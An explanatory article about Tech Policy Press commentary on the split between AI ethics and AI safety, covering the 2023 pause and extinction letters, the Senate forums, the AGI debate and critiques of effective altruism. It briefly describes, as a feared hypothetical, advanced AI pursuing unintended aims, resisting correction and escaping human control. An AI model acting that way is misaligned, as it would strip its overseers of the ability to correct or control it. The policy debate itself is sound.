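# Tech Policy Press commentary on the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

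## What is Tech Policy Press, and how did the 2023 letters on AI risk divide its field?

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. Since 2023 its contributors have argued over which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve attention first. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced systems, including the loss of human control over them. In this dispute, "AI safety" usually refers to people who think AI could end humanity. The two groups disagreed well before ChatGPT, but two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the dispute to newspapers and the US Senate. Some of the letters' sharpest critics have written for Tech Policy Press or spoken on its podcast.

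### The outlet and its authors

Tech Policy Press says it seeks to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". Justin Hendrix, the chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board. Hendrix had earlier run NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist. The editors list six areas of concern, including concentrated power, markets and labour, privacy and surveillance, elections, and "racism, bigotry, violence & oppression". Nearly all of this falls within the field of AI ethics. Human extinction is not on the list, although nothing in the mission excludes it.

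The founders and small donors paid for the start of Tech Policy Press. It received grants in 2022 from the Knight Foundation and from the Omidyar Network (for a study of encrypted messaging apps), and in 2023 from Reset.tech. In 2024 and 2025 it received money from a longer list of funders, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the search company DuckDuckGo. Critics of AI safety often ask who funds it, so it is fair to ask the same about Tech Policy Press. Open Philanthropy, which has financed much of AI safety research, is not among its donors. The editors state that donors have no say in what they publish, and they acknowledge that they sometimes run pieces by people whose organisations share their funders.

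Outside contributors write much of what Tech Policy Press publishes. Opinion essays run under the label "Perspective" and expert pieces under "Analysis". The site also has a newsletter, a fellowship programme and a podcast, which Hendrix hosts. Staff and outside contributors sometimes write together. For example, two consultants who advise foundations and nonprofits wrote *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* with Hendrix and his assistant editor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

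Tech Policy Press states in a standing notice that opinions belong to the authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the outlet, its board or its masthead. Even Hendrix's news report on the first of the 2023 letters included a line saying that the views were his. A signed essay is therefore good evidence of its author's views but not of the outlet's. Editors do choose whom to publish, however. When Hendrix (2025) introduced the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as occasional contributors in *Taking on the AI Con*, readers could fairly conclude that he found their scepticism worth airing, though not that he shared all of it.

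### Two camps, each in its own terms

Four terms recur in the argument. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its donors fund a large share of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay against lumping such movements together, defines it a little more mildly, as the view that the long-term effects of our actions are one of the most important considerations in ethics. People can fear extinction from AI without accepting effective altruism or longtermism, because if it could happen within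 a few decades, it threatens people alive now.

People in AI safety worry about highly capable systems. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the aims its makers intended. If it pursues other aims and can plan, gather resources and resist correction, people may not get a second chance to fix it. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has worked on this problem for two decades. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued to US senators that general AI systems differ from earlier technologies, that the playbook of the last fifty years will not work for them, and that we should expect to lose control of the future to them.

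People in AI ethics start from institutions. Employers, police forces, welfare offices and platforms already use AI to make decisions about people, and the damage falls hardest on those with the least power to contest it. People in AI ethics therefore ask who controls a system and who answers for it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from "the people who control it" rather than from the technology. This view is compatible with concern about the future. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to AGI as the sole focus, because highly capable models "already demand urgent governance".

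"AI safety" and "AI ethics" are useful shorthand for the two camps, but some critics reject the labels. In July 2023 Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, complained about journalists who kept asking her about a "schism" between the two. In the post, which OODA Loop reprinted, she called that framing ahistorical because a schism requires a group that was once united, and she did not think there had been one. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objects to the word "safety" for a different reason. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, his essay for Tech Policy Press, grants that AI should be safe and credits the many people who are making it safer. But he fears that a campaign for "safety" will produce a "techno-bureaucracy" of audits and evaluations that leaves the companies' appetite for data unchallenged.

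### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduced the text on the Effective Altruism Forum early on 29 March. The letter opens with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity".

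Tech Policy Press covered the letter that same day. In *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, Hendrix (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He said in his first sentence that Musk funded and advised the institute. He also reported that the signatories wanted experts to spend the six months writing safety protocols for advanced AI, which independent outsiders would audit and oversee, and that other AI development could continue.

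The letter centred on four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? Hendrix's article is chiefly useful for showing how experts disagreed about the letter. Bender welcomed the question about propaganda and dismissed the rest as "unhinged AI hype" that helps companies sell their products, though she agreed with parts of the policy proposals. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would make present harms harder to tackle and benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution thought its hypotheticals were badly grounded in what large models are, but he strongly endorsed its call for independent audits. Marcus, whom Hendrix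 quoted from Reuters, thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit.

The piece includes the views of Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the year before. He liked the idea of a pause, but wanted it to cover systems already in use, come with a plan for what would follow, and acknowledge both the harms AI was already causing and the guardrails people had already proposed. He saw none of that in the letter. Hendrix also described those guardrails at length. He quoted the *Blueprint* on the option of not deploying a system, or of withdrawing it, and discussed the US standards agency's risk framework, the state bills of 2022 and the coming European AI Act. This presents the letter as a late arrival in a field that already had its own policy agenda. Hendrix did not interview anyone from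 the institute, so the article's case for the letter rests on the letter's text and one line from Marcus.

Two days later, the institute drew the boundary that Venkatasubramanian had objected to. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was not asking for a pause on all AI research or on systems already on the market. Here the two camps differed over more than tone. Stopping the training of stronger models while leaving current ones running makes sense to someone who fears the next model, but it doesn't help someone who fears what employers and governments do with the current ones.

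The best-known reply came from Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper, had warned that large language models string words together without any grasp of meaning, absorb the prejudices of their training text and cost a great deal to run. They published their reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded; the notes to *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*, a Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode with Bender, link to it. They accused the letter's backers of ignoring actual harms: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few firms. They attributed the omission to longtermism. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, and said people in AI ethics had been making them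 for years. They called for regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their systems and what data they use.

The charge is only partly fair. Propaganda and job losses are among the letter's four questions, so its authors had not ignored every harm on the critics' list. But they wrote about both as things that machines might do to everyone. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors wanted statements about which companies were doing what to whom, and the letter contained few of those.

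The letter also attracted false signatures. A reader of the LessWrong post *FLI open letter*, which reproduced the text, objected that the form did too little to stop people from submitting false names. Hendrix reported that the institute had to remove a false signature of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When Hendrix wrote, the list still included the fictional assassin John Wick, with his occupation given as massage therapist. The letter had more than 30,000 supporters by September, but no lab paused. Its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" between them.

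### The extinction statement

The second text, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was a single sentence. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause, law or agency, which made it easy to sign for people who agreed on little else. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists.

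The chief executives' signatures changed the argument. Critics of the pause letter could suspect that outsiders were helping the industry by accident, but now the heads of the three leading labs had signed a warning about their own products. They may have been candid, or they may have been advertising how powerful those products were, and the wording of the sentence doesn't show which.

Lazar and colleagues replied the same day. They accepted that AI capabilities had leapt in 2023 and brought new risks, perhaps including a higher chance that some future system would go rogue. But they disputed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They wrote that a global priority should be among humanity's most important and most urgent problems, and they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

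Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered the complaint about priorities on Twitter, writing that societies can manage several risks at once and that the choice was not "either/or" but "yes/and". In the press release, he named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that people were already grappling with, and asked industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group on the ethics side. One would make developers legally liable for the harms their systems cause, which the centre pointed out would cover everything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. Another would ensure that people can override an automated decision.

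The logic of "yes/and" is hard to fault, since worrying about one danger does not make another less real. But the critics' distraction argument is about limited newspaper space, grant money and legislative time. Whether talk of extinction takes these away from present harms is a factual question that can't be settled with a slogan. The newsletter is better evidence for Hendrycks's side because it names specific rules that would serve both camps. Bengio, who signed both texts, takes a similar view in *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, where he calls the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

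### Tech Policy Press in the second half of 2023

A month after the extinction statement, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Bender and Hanna, DAIR's director of research, in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*. The two host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a comic podcast in which they critique inflated claims about AI. None of them names either letter in the interview, but they discuss the same dispute throughout. Hendrix suggested that AI had become an article of faith that would lead us to "the Promised Land". Bender fully agreed, and said that people who speak against it are "branded as a heretic"; someone had recently called her and Gebru "capability deniers". She thought enthusiasts were reading meaning into text that a machine had merely "extruded". Hanna put more emphasis on money, and described the faith as ideology on top of the huge sums that investors were putting into the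 field.

Bender and Hanna were talking about the models of mid-2023. Later systems can do much more, so the charge of capability denial has more force now. Their policy advice depends much less on what the models can do. Asked what policymakers should do differently, Bender said they should state plainly that a chatbot is not a source of information or a replacement for a therapist, and should look at how management uses the technology "to displace and weaken labor". Hanna praised a joint letter in which four US agencies said that existing law already let them act against discriminatory or deceptive uses of AI. She also described the National Eating Disorders hotline, whose staff unionised and promptly lost their jobs to a chatbot named Tessa, which then gave bad advice. Her argument hardly depends on Tessa's poor performance, because she said employers can hold down wages "even if these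 things work or not".

Bender had included the pause letter's question about automating away all the jobs among those she called hype, yet three months later she put labour near the top of her own list of harms. The two positions are consistent because the letter describes jobs disappearing once machines can do them, while Bender describes managers taking jobs away, which a union or a regulator can stop. She added that these harms get too little notice because "everyone's looking at the shiny new toy". This is a version of the distraction argument in which the product, rather than talk of extinction, draws attention away from the harms.

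By autumn the argument had reached governments. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, covered only the most advanced models. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the summit pushed long-term risks to the front of the discussion, which caused some controversy. In Washington, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums". Gabby Miller followed them for Tech Policy Press from September to December in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), to show which people and ideas were influencing lawmakers. By Miller's count, 108 people attended the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

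The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The seventeen guests included Bengio, Russell and Bourgon from one camp, and Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, and the data scientist Renée Cummings from the other. Executives, investors and a representative of the AFL-CIO union federation also attended. Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI brings catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Some guests found it surreal to hear the phrase in the Senate. Bourgon gave a figure in double digits and told Miller that he did not much care about the exact number, since the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, arguing that we are deciding what will happen rather than forecasting it like the weather.

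Russell also noticed that the guests who put their p(doom) at zero were, "almost perfectly", the ones with a financial interest in AI. This counts against the suspicion Narayanan had voiced in March, because if talk of catastrophe served the companies, their people should have been the ones promoting it. Russell's remark is weak evidence, since he was a leading signatory of the pause letter and was describing a closed meeting from memory. The lab chiefs who signed the extinction statement are also an obvious exception to any rule that people with a financial interest in AI are less worried about it. Other guests told Miller that the room had quickly dismissed the theory that alarm about AI is a ploy by companies like OpenAI to keep competitors out.

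Many of the guests thought AGI was possible and would arrive soon. Okezue Bell of the youth-led nonprofit Fidutam told Miller that the guests disagreed over whether AGI should be the main disaster to plan for. Bell's group held that discrimination and disinformation, if left alone, could themselves "snowball into existential, large-scale risks", and several people in the room argued that working on near-term problems was the way to prevent the long-term ones.

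## Does talk of AGI and extinction draw policy away from present harms?

In 2025 several critics writing for Tech Policy Press turned from extinction to AGI. On 21 January Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon". He and President Trump were launching Stargate, a data-centre programme involving OpenAI and Oracle. Three essays and a podcast that followed argue that nobody has properly defined AGI, that it is not near, and that talk of it keeps governments from problems they could deal with now. These claims need different evidence, and the complaint about definitions has held up much better than the forecast that AGI is not near.

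### Four pieces on AGI

Hanna and Bender (2025) start their argument in *The Myth of AGI* with how the term is defined. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think companies mostly choose definitions that suit their finances, and that the vagueness helps the companies' owners avoid accountability while they collect investment and public money.

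Hanna and Bender say that belief in AGI leads politicians to see a program that predicts words as a remedy for social problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for example, has suggested using AI against traffic and homelessness. The belief also lets executives promise future abundance in place of present obligations. Sam Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", a variation on universal basic income in which everyone would own a small share of access to an AGI. Hanna and Bender again see a kind of faith behind all this. Some believers, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, expect a superintelligence to save us, and others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear that it will kill us. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI motivated Stargate and helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives had passed in its funding bill.

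Both policy examples involve promises of AGI rather than warnings about it. A ban on state AI laws would also stop states from regulating catastrophic risks, so people in AI safety had their own reason to oppose it. The essay makes a plausible case that AGI enthusiasts have influenced Washington, but it gives no example of a law or programme that resulted from fear of extinction. Hanna and Bender write that many people who focus on AGI want to abandon all other socially useful research, but they quote nobody who says so.

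The claim that AGI is not near comes mainly from Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who was then a Tech Policy Press fellow. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

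The survey supports less than his title suggests. The question he quotes is about a method and mentions no date, so a researcher who expected a better method within two years could have answered "very unlikely" and still thought AGI was close. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, while 31% took those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose to answer questions about AGI. The 77% who put an acceptable level of risk ahead of a race to AGI aren't evidence for either camp, because most people in AI safety would give the same answer.

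Salvaggio's other arguments come from a paper he wrote with fifteen colleagues from industry, universities and policy groups. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
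- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts make claims hard to test, and researchers treat a product that works as proof of a theory.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: money, circumstance or luck decides which goals the field adopts, whatever their merit.
- Generality debt: developers count on a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for.
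- Normalised exclusion: whole communities and disciplines have no say in the field's goals.

Salvaggio's essay has a good example of the illusion of consensus in the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. The two went through about half a dozen descriptions of AGI and seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which, Salvaggio points out, could describe a pocket calculator. He finds generality debt among experts who accept rising energy use today in the hope that AGI will provide a solution to the climate crisis. The paper recommends that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more kinds of people help choose them.

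Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, interviewed three of the paper's authors, who did not agree on everything. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, a data scientist, had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful. He said that every problem on the paper's list of bad scientific habits exists without AGI, though the vague language around AGI makes them worse. Salvaggio called AGI "a way of organizing society" rather than a technology, and said policymakers should judge it as they would any political proposal. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said officials should ask what, specifically, a system should be useful for, and what its makers must demonstrate before anyone accepts that it is useful.

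Mitchell also predicted that organisations would soon declare that they had reached AGI, because so much money had already gone into it. Eleven months later, a commentary in *Nature* announced that AGI had arrived. It argued that we don't demand perfection of people before we call them intelligent, and that language models now do well enough in enough fields to meet the same standard. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this argument assumes functionalism, the theory that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argued that using this behaviour as the test is circular, because engineers build language models to produce it. He would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

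He accepts that the difference hardly matters for some work, such as coding, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. But he thinks it matters a great deal when a lonely person turns to a chatbot for comfort, or when someone uses a model in a study of police brutality, because a model can produce the words without having the experience people expect behind them.

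### What each claim needs

The four pieces easily show that AGI is ill-defined, since this only requires showing that people use the term in incompatible ways. Inconsistent usage is not evidence of what machines can or can't do, now or later.

To show that AGI is not near, a critic needs to define it and then make a forecast. Salvaggio's March 2025 essay says AGI is unlikely in the near term but doesn't define it. If "AGI" has no settled meaning, neither does that forecast. AGI might arrive in a year of strong sales under the profit test in the leaked agreement, but it might never arrive under Salvaggio's own later standard, which requires actual discernment.

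The distraction argument requires the most support, because two things must be true. Talk of AGI or extinction must take attention, money and legislative time that present harms would otherwise have received, rather than tax or trade. Present harms must also deserve those resources more, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. If a system that could escape human control were three years away, a senator who moved a hearing from hiring software to loss of control might be making a sensible choice. The critics would then have shown that one problem displaced another, but not that it was a distraction.

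### Testing the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from press articles and blog posts to check it step by step. Most of them are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

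Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is causing it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a lawmaker worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

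Their doubts about causes are persuasive, but their evidence on legislation is thin, mostly one governor's decisions and one executive order. They also examine only talk of existential risk, while Hanna and Bender object largely to promises of abundance, which could distort policy even if warnings of extinction never did.

For evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the AI safety camp. In late 2023 he looked at five kinds of evidence:

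- Policy: President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- Google searches: interest in AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after existential risk reached the news in the spring of 2023.
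- Twitter followers: AI ethics advocates seemed to gain them faster than before, and Bender was among those whose numbers jumped.
- Funding: foundations kept giving. DAIR, where Hanna works, received $1.1 million from the Ford Foundation that August.
- Environmentalism: he asked whether worry about climate change had drawn attention from air pollution and the loss of habitats, and found no clear answer.

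Grunewald wrote that none of this was conclusive. He admitted that his statistical model of the search data probably left out other influences. He also acknowledged that foundations can take months to change their priorities, so grants made in 2023 could not rule out a later decline. He had also come to think that the question was a poor one, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have nothing left to argue about. He wrote that it would be better to discuss the risks themselves.

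Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

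The items about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential threats also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect was weaker in the third. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

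One result in the second experiment favours the critics. The existential items lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was probably noise, since the estimate in the third and largest experiment was slightly positive. Even so, the paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

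The design also limits the findings. People rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A legislative committee has limited time, so attention to one danger leaves less for others. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas a senator may hear from lobbyists for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

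Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, and that nearer harms such as job losses and damage to mental health raise more concern. If extinction talk has displaced anything, it has probably done so among officials and funders rather than the public. Lobbyists can weaken a bill without changing public opinion. To detect such influence, researchers would need lobbying records, committee calendars and drafts of bills, along with a credible estimate of what legislators would otherwise have done. Rough counts are mixed, since doomsday scenarios took up only one of Schumer's nine forums but most of the British roundtables on risk.

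### Is AGI still far off in late 2026?

Salvaggio wrote in March 2025 that AGI was "hardly right around the corner". Progress since then has been much faster than that phrase suggests. In November 2026 AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

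These results don't fit well with Salvaggio's February 2026 essay, in which he describes language models as shuffling words and says they "do not understand a problem". A formal proof resembles his own example of code, because it either passes the checker or doesn't. By his own reasoning, a machine that behaves as if it can prove theorems is hard to tell from one that can, though he can still deny that Claude understood the invariant subspace problem.

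No behaviour, however impressive, could refute his argument about understanding, so a government can't use it to predict what a system will be able to do next year. The argument also doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI, because a machine that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and resists correction, could do the same damage whether or not it has an inner life.

None of this proves that AGI is close. Computers can check a mathematical proof, but they can't check most legal advice or care work in the same way, and informed people still disagree widely about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned an earlier, longer forecast and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should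 do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. But Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is too high for a government to treat AGI as a fantasy.

The AAAI figure may still be right about scaling, since it is debatable whether today's systems are bigger versions of the models of early 2025 or something new, but it is poor evidence about dates. In their paper on AGI as a north-star goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against relying on such majorities, recalling that the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. AAAI itself observed, in its chapter on ethics and safety, that advances in language models had made some "futuristic" worries no longer futuristic.

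The complaint that AGI is poorly defined still holds, and the forecasts show why it is useful. Patel's dates are for when AI matches the best researchers and then the best experts, while Erdil's median is for full automation. A reader who took each as a date for "AGI" would overestimate how far apart the forecasts are, and a law that used the term without defining it could cause the same confusion. Mitchell's questions about what a system is for and what would show that it works are as useful for strong systems as for weak ones.

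Hanna and Bender's doubts about AI as a cure for social problems also hold up in part. They argued that believers were wrong to expect autonomous science, among other things, from a program that predicts words, and in mathematics that scepticism now looks mistaken. Their doubts hold up better for homelessness, because a city that knows how to house people still needs land, money and votes to do it.

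The question of who sets the goals has become more pressing. Salvaggio noted in 2025 that labour unions had very little say in a project that most of its backers expect to transform work. If Patel is right about 2030, unions have only a few years to gain more of a say.

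## What do its contributors object to in effective altruism's influence on policy?

In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), a digital-rights advocate now at Northeastern University, also asks who decides what AI is for. She thinks a few very rich men do, and that their beliefs matter as well as their profits. She tells her colleagues in tech policy that they can't keep judging proposals as if the United States were still a functioning democracy.

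She starts from political economy, the study of how economics, policy, politics and power influence one another. She says technology executives grew rich because the public failed to regulate commercial surveillance, break up monopolies or tax great fortunes properly. When the European Union and the Biden administration tried to regulate AI, those executives sided with Donald Trump rather than accept lower profits. She thinks the central political project behind AI hype is to eliminate the need for labour, and with it the economic argument for labour rights. She expects "AI for Good" programmes to fail if they ignore the industry's politics, because an industry with these aims will mostly build products that serve them.

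Maréchal calls economic interest the simplest explanation for all this, but an incomplete one. She also blames TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres's name for a group of ideologies common in Silicon Valley. In her account, some of the world's richest people believe they are about to create a mind far superior to ours, that we should trust it with moral decisions, and that our descendants will fuse with machines and colonise space. People who think they have a duty to bring this about can treat privacy, risk assessments and even democracy as "speed bumps".

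Maréchal's essay discusses effective altruists in only two sentences. In one, she writes that they "flood the tech policy domain with cash" and fund think tanks and advocacy groups "dedicated to the AI utopia that was promised". In the other, she describes the 2026 primaries as a proxy war between "two rival TESCREAL camps": Trump-aligned accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and effective altruists concerned with existential risk. Among the industry's leaders, she makes a partial exception for Dario Amodei of Anthropic because he opposes killer robots and domestic mass surveillance, though she finds it telling that the bar is so low.

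Maréchal objects to both effective altruists' ideas and their money. Other critics object to the access the money buys in Washington. These objections are separate, since someone could reject the ideas and see nothing improper in the grants, or share the fear of extinction and still want to know who pays a senator's adviser.

### The ideas

Of TESCREAL's seven parts, the last two are effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan, who dislikes the term, explains the other five in Asterisk roughly as follows:

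- Transhumanism: we should use technology to enhance ourselves, for example with new senses or indefinitely long lives.
- Extropianism: we should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism: nearly the same thing as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to help people reason better and make better decisions.

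Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies overlap and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The clearest link is Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In *Through to Thriving*, an interview for Tech Policy Press (Navaroli, 2025), Gebru recalled wondering why people were so obsessed with AGI. She found an answer in her research with Torres: "wow, eugenics. This is what they're motivated by." She didn't single out effective altruism or mention AI safety.

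In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the science journalist Adam Becker told Hendrix (2025) that the tech industry's ideas about the future come from eugenics and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction". He thinks these ideas appeal to executives because they offer "moral absolution", freeing those who expect AI to bring paradise from worrying about laws, ethics or even death.

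Becker also objected to measuring everything, because if only measurable things matter, the universe looks like a store of resources to use efficiently, and growth must never stop. He pointed out that if energy use grew by 3% a year, we would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of centuries, and the sun's entire output a thousand years later. This criticism could apply to effective altruists, who compare charities by calculating how much good each dollar does. But Hendrix, not Becker, brought them up, in a question about racism and sexism in their circles, and neither man named longtermism. Becker's examples were mostly people who build AI or invest in it, such as Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

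The history is worth knowing, but it doesn't determine whether the ideas are right. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists, and nobody rejects the correlation coefficient because they developed it. The charge is stronger when a current belief resembles the old one, such as the belief that a single measure of intelligence shows what people are worth. It is very weak against someone who buys malaria nets or doubts that engineers can control a powerful AI.

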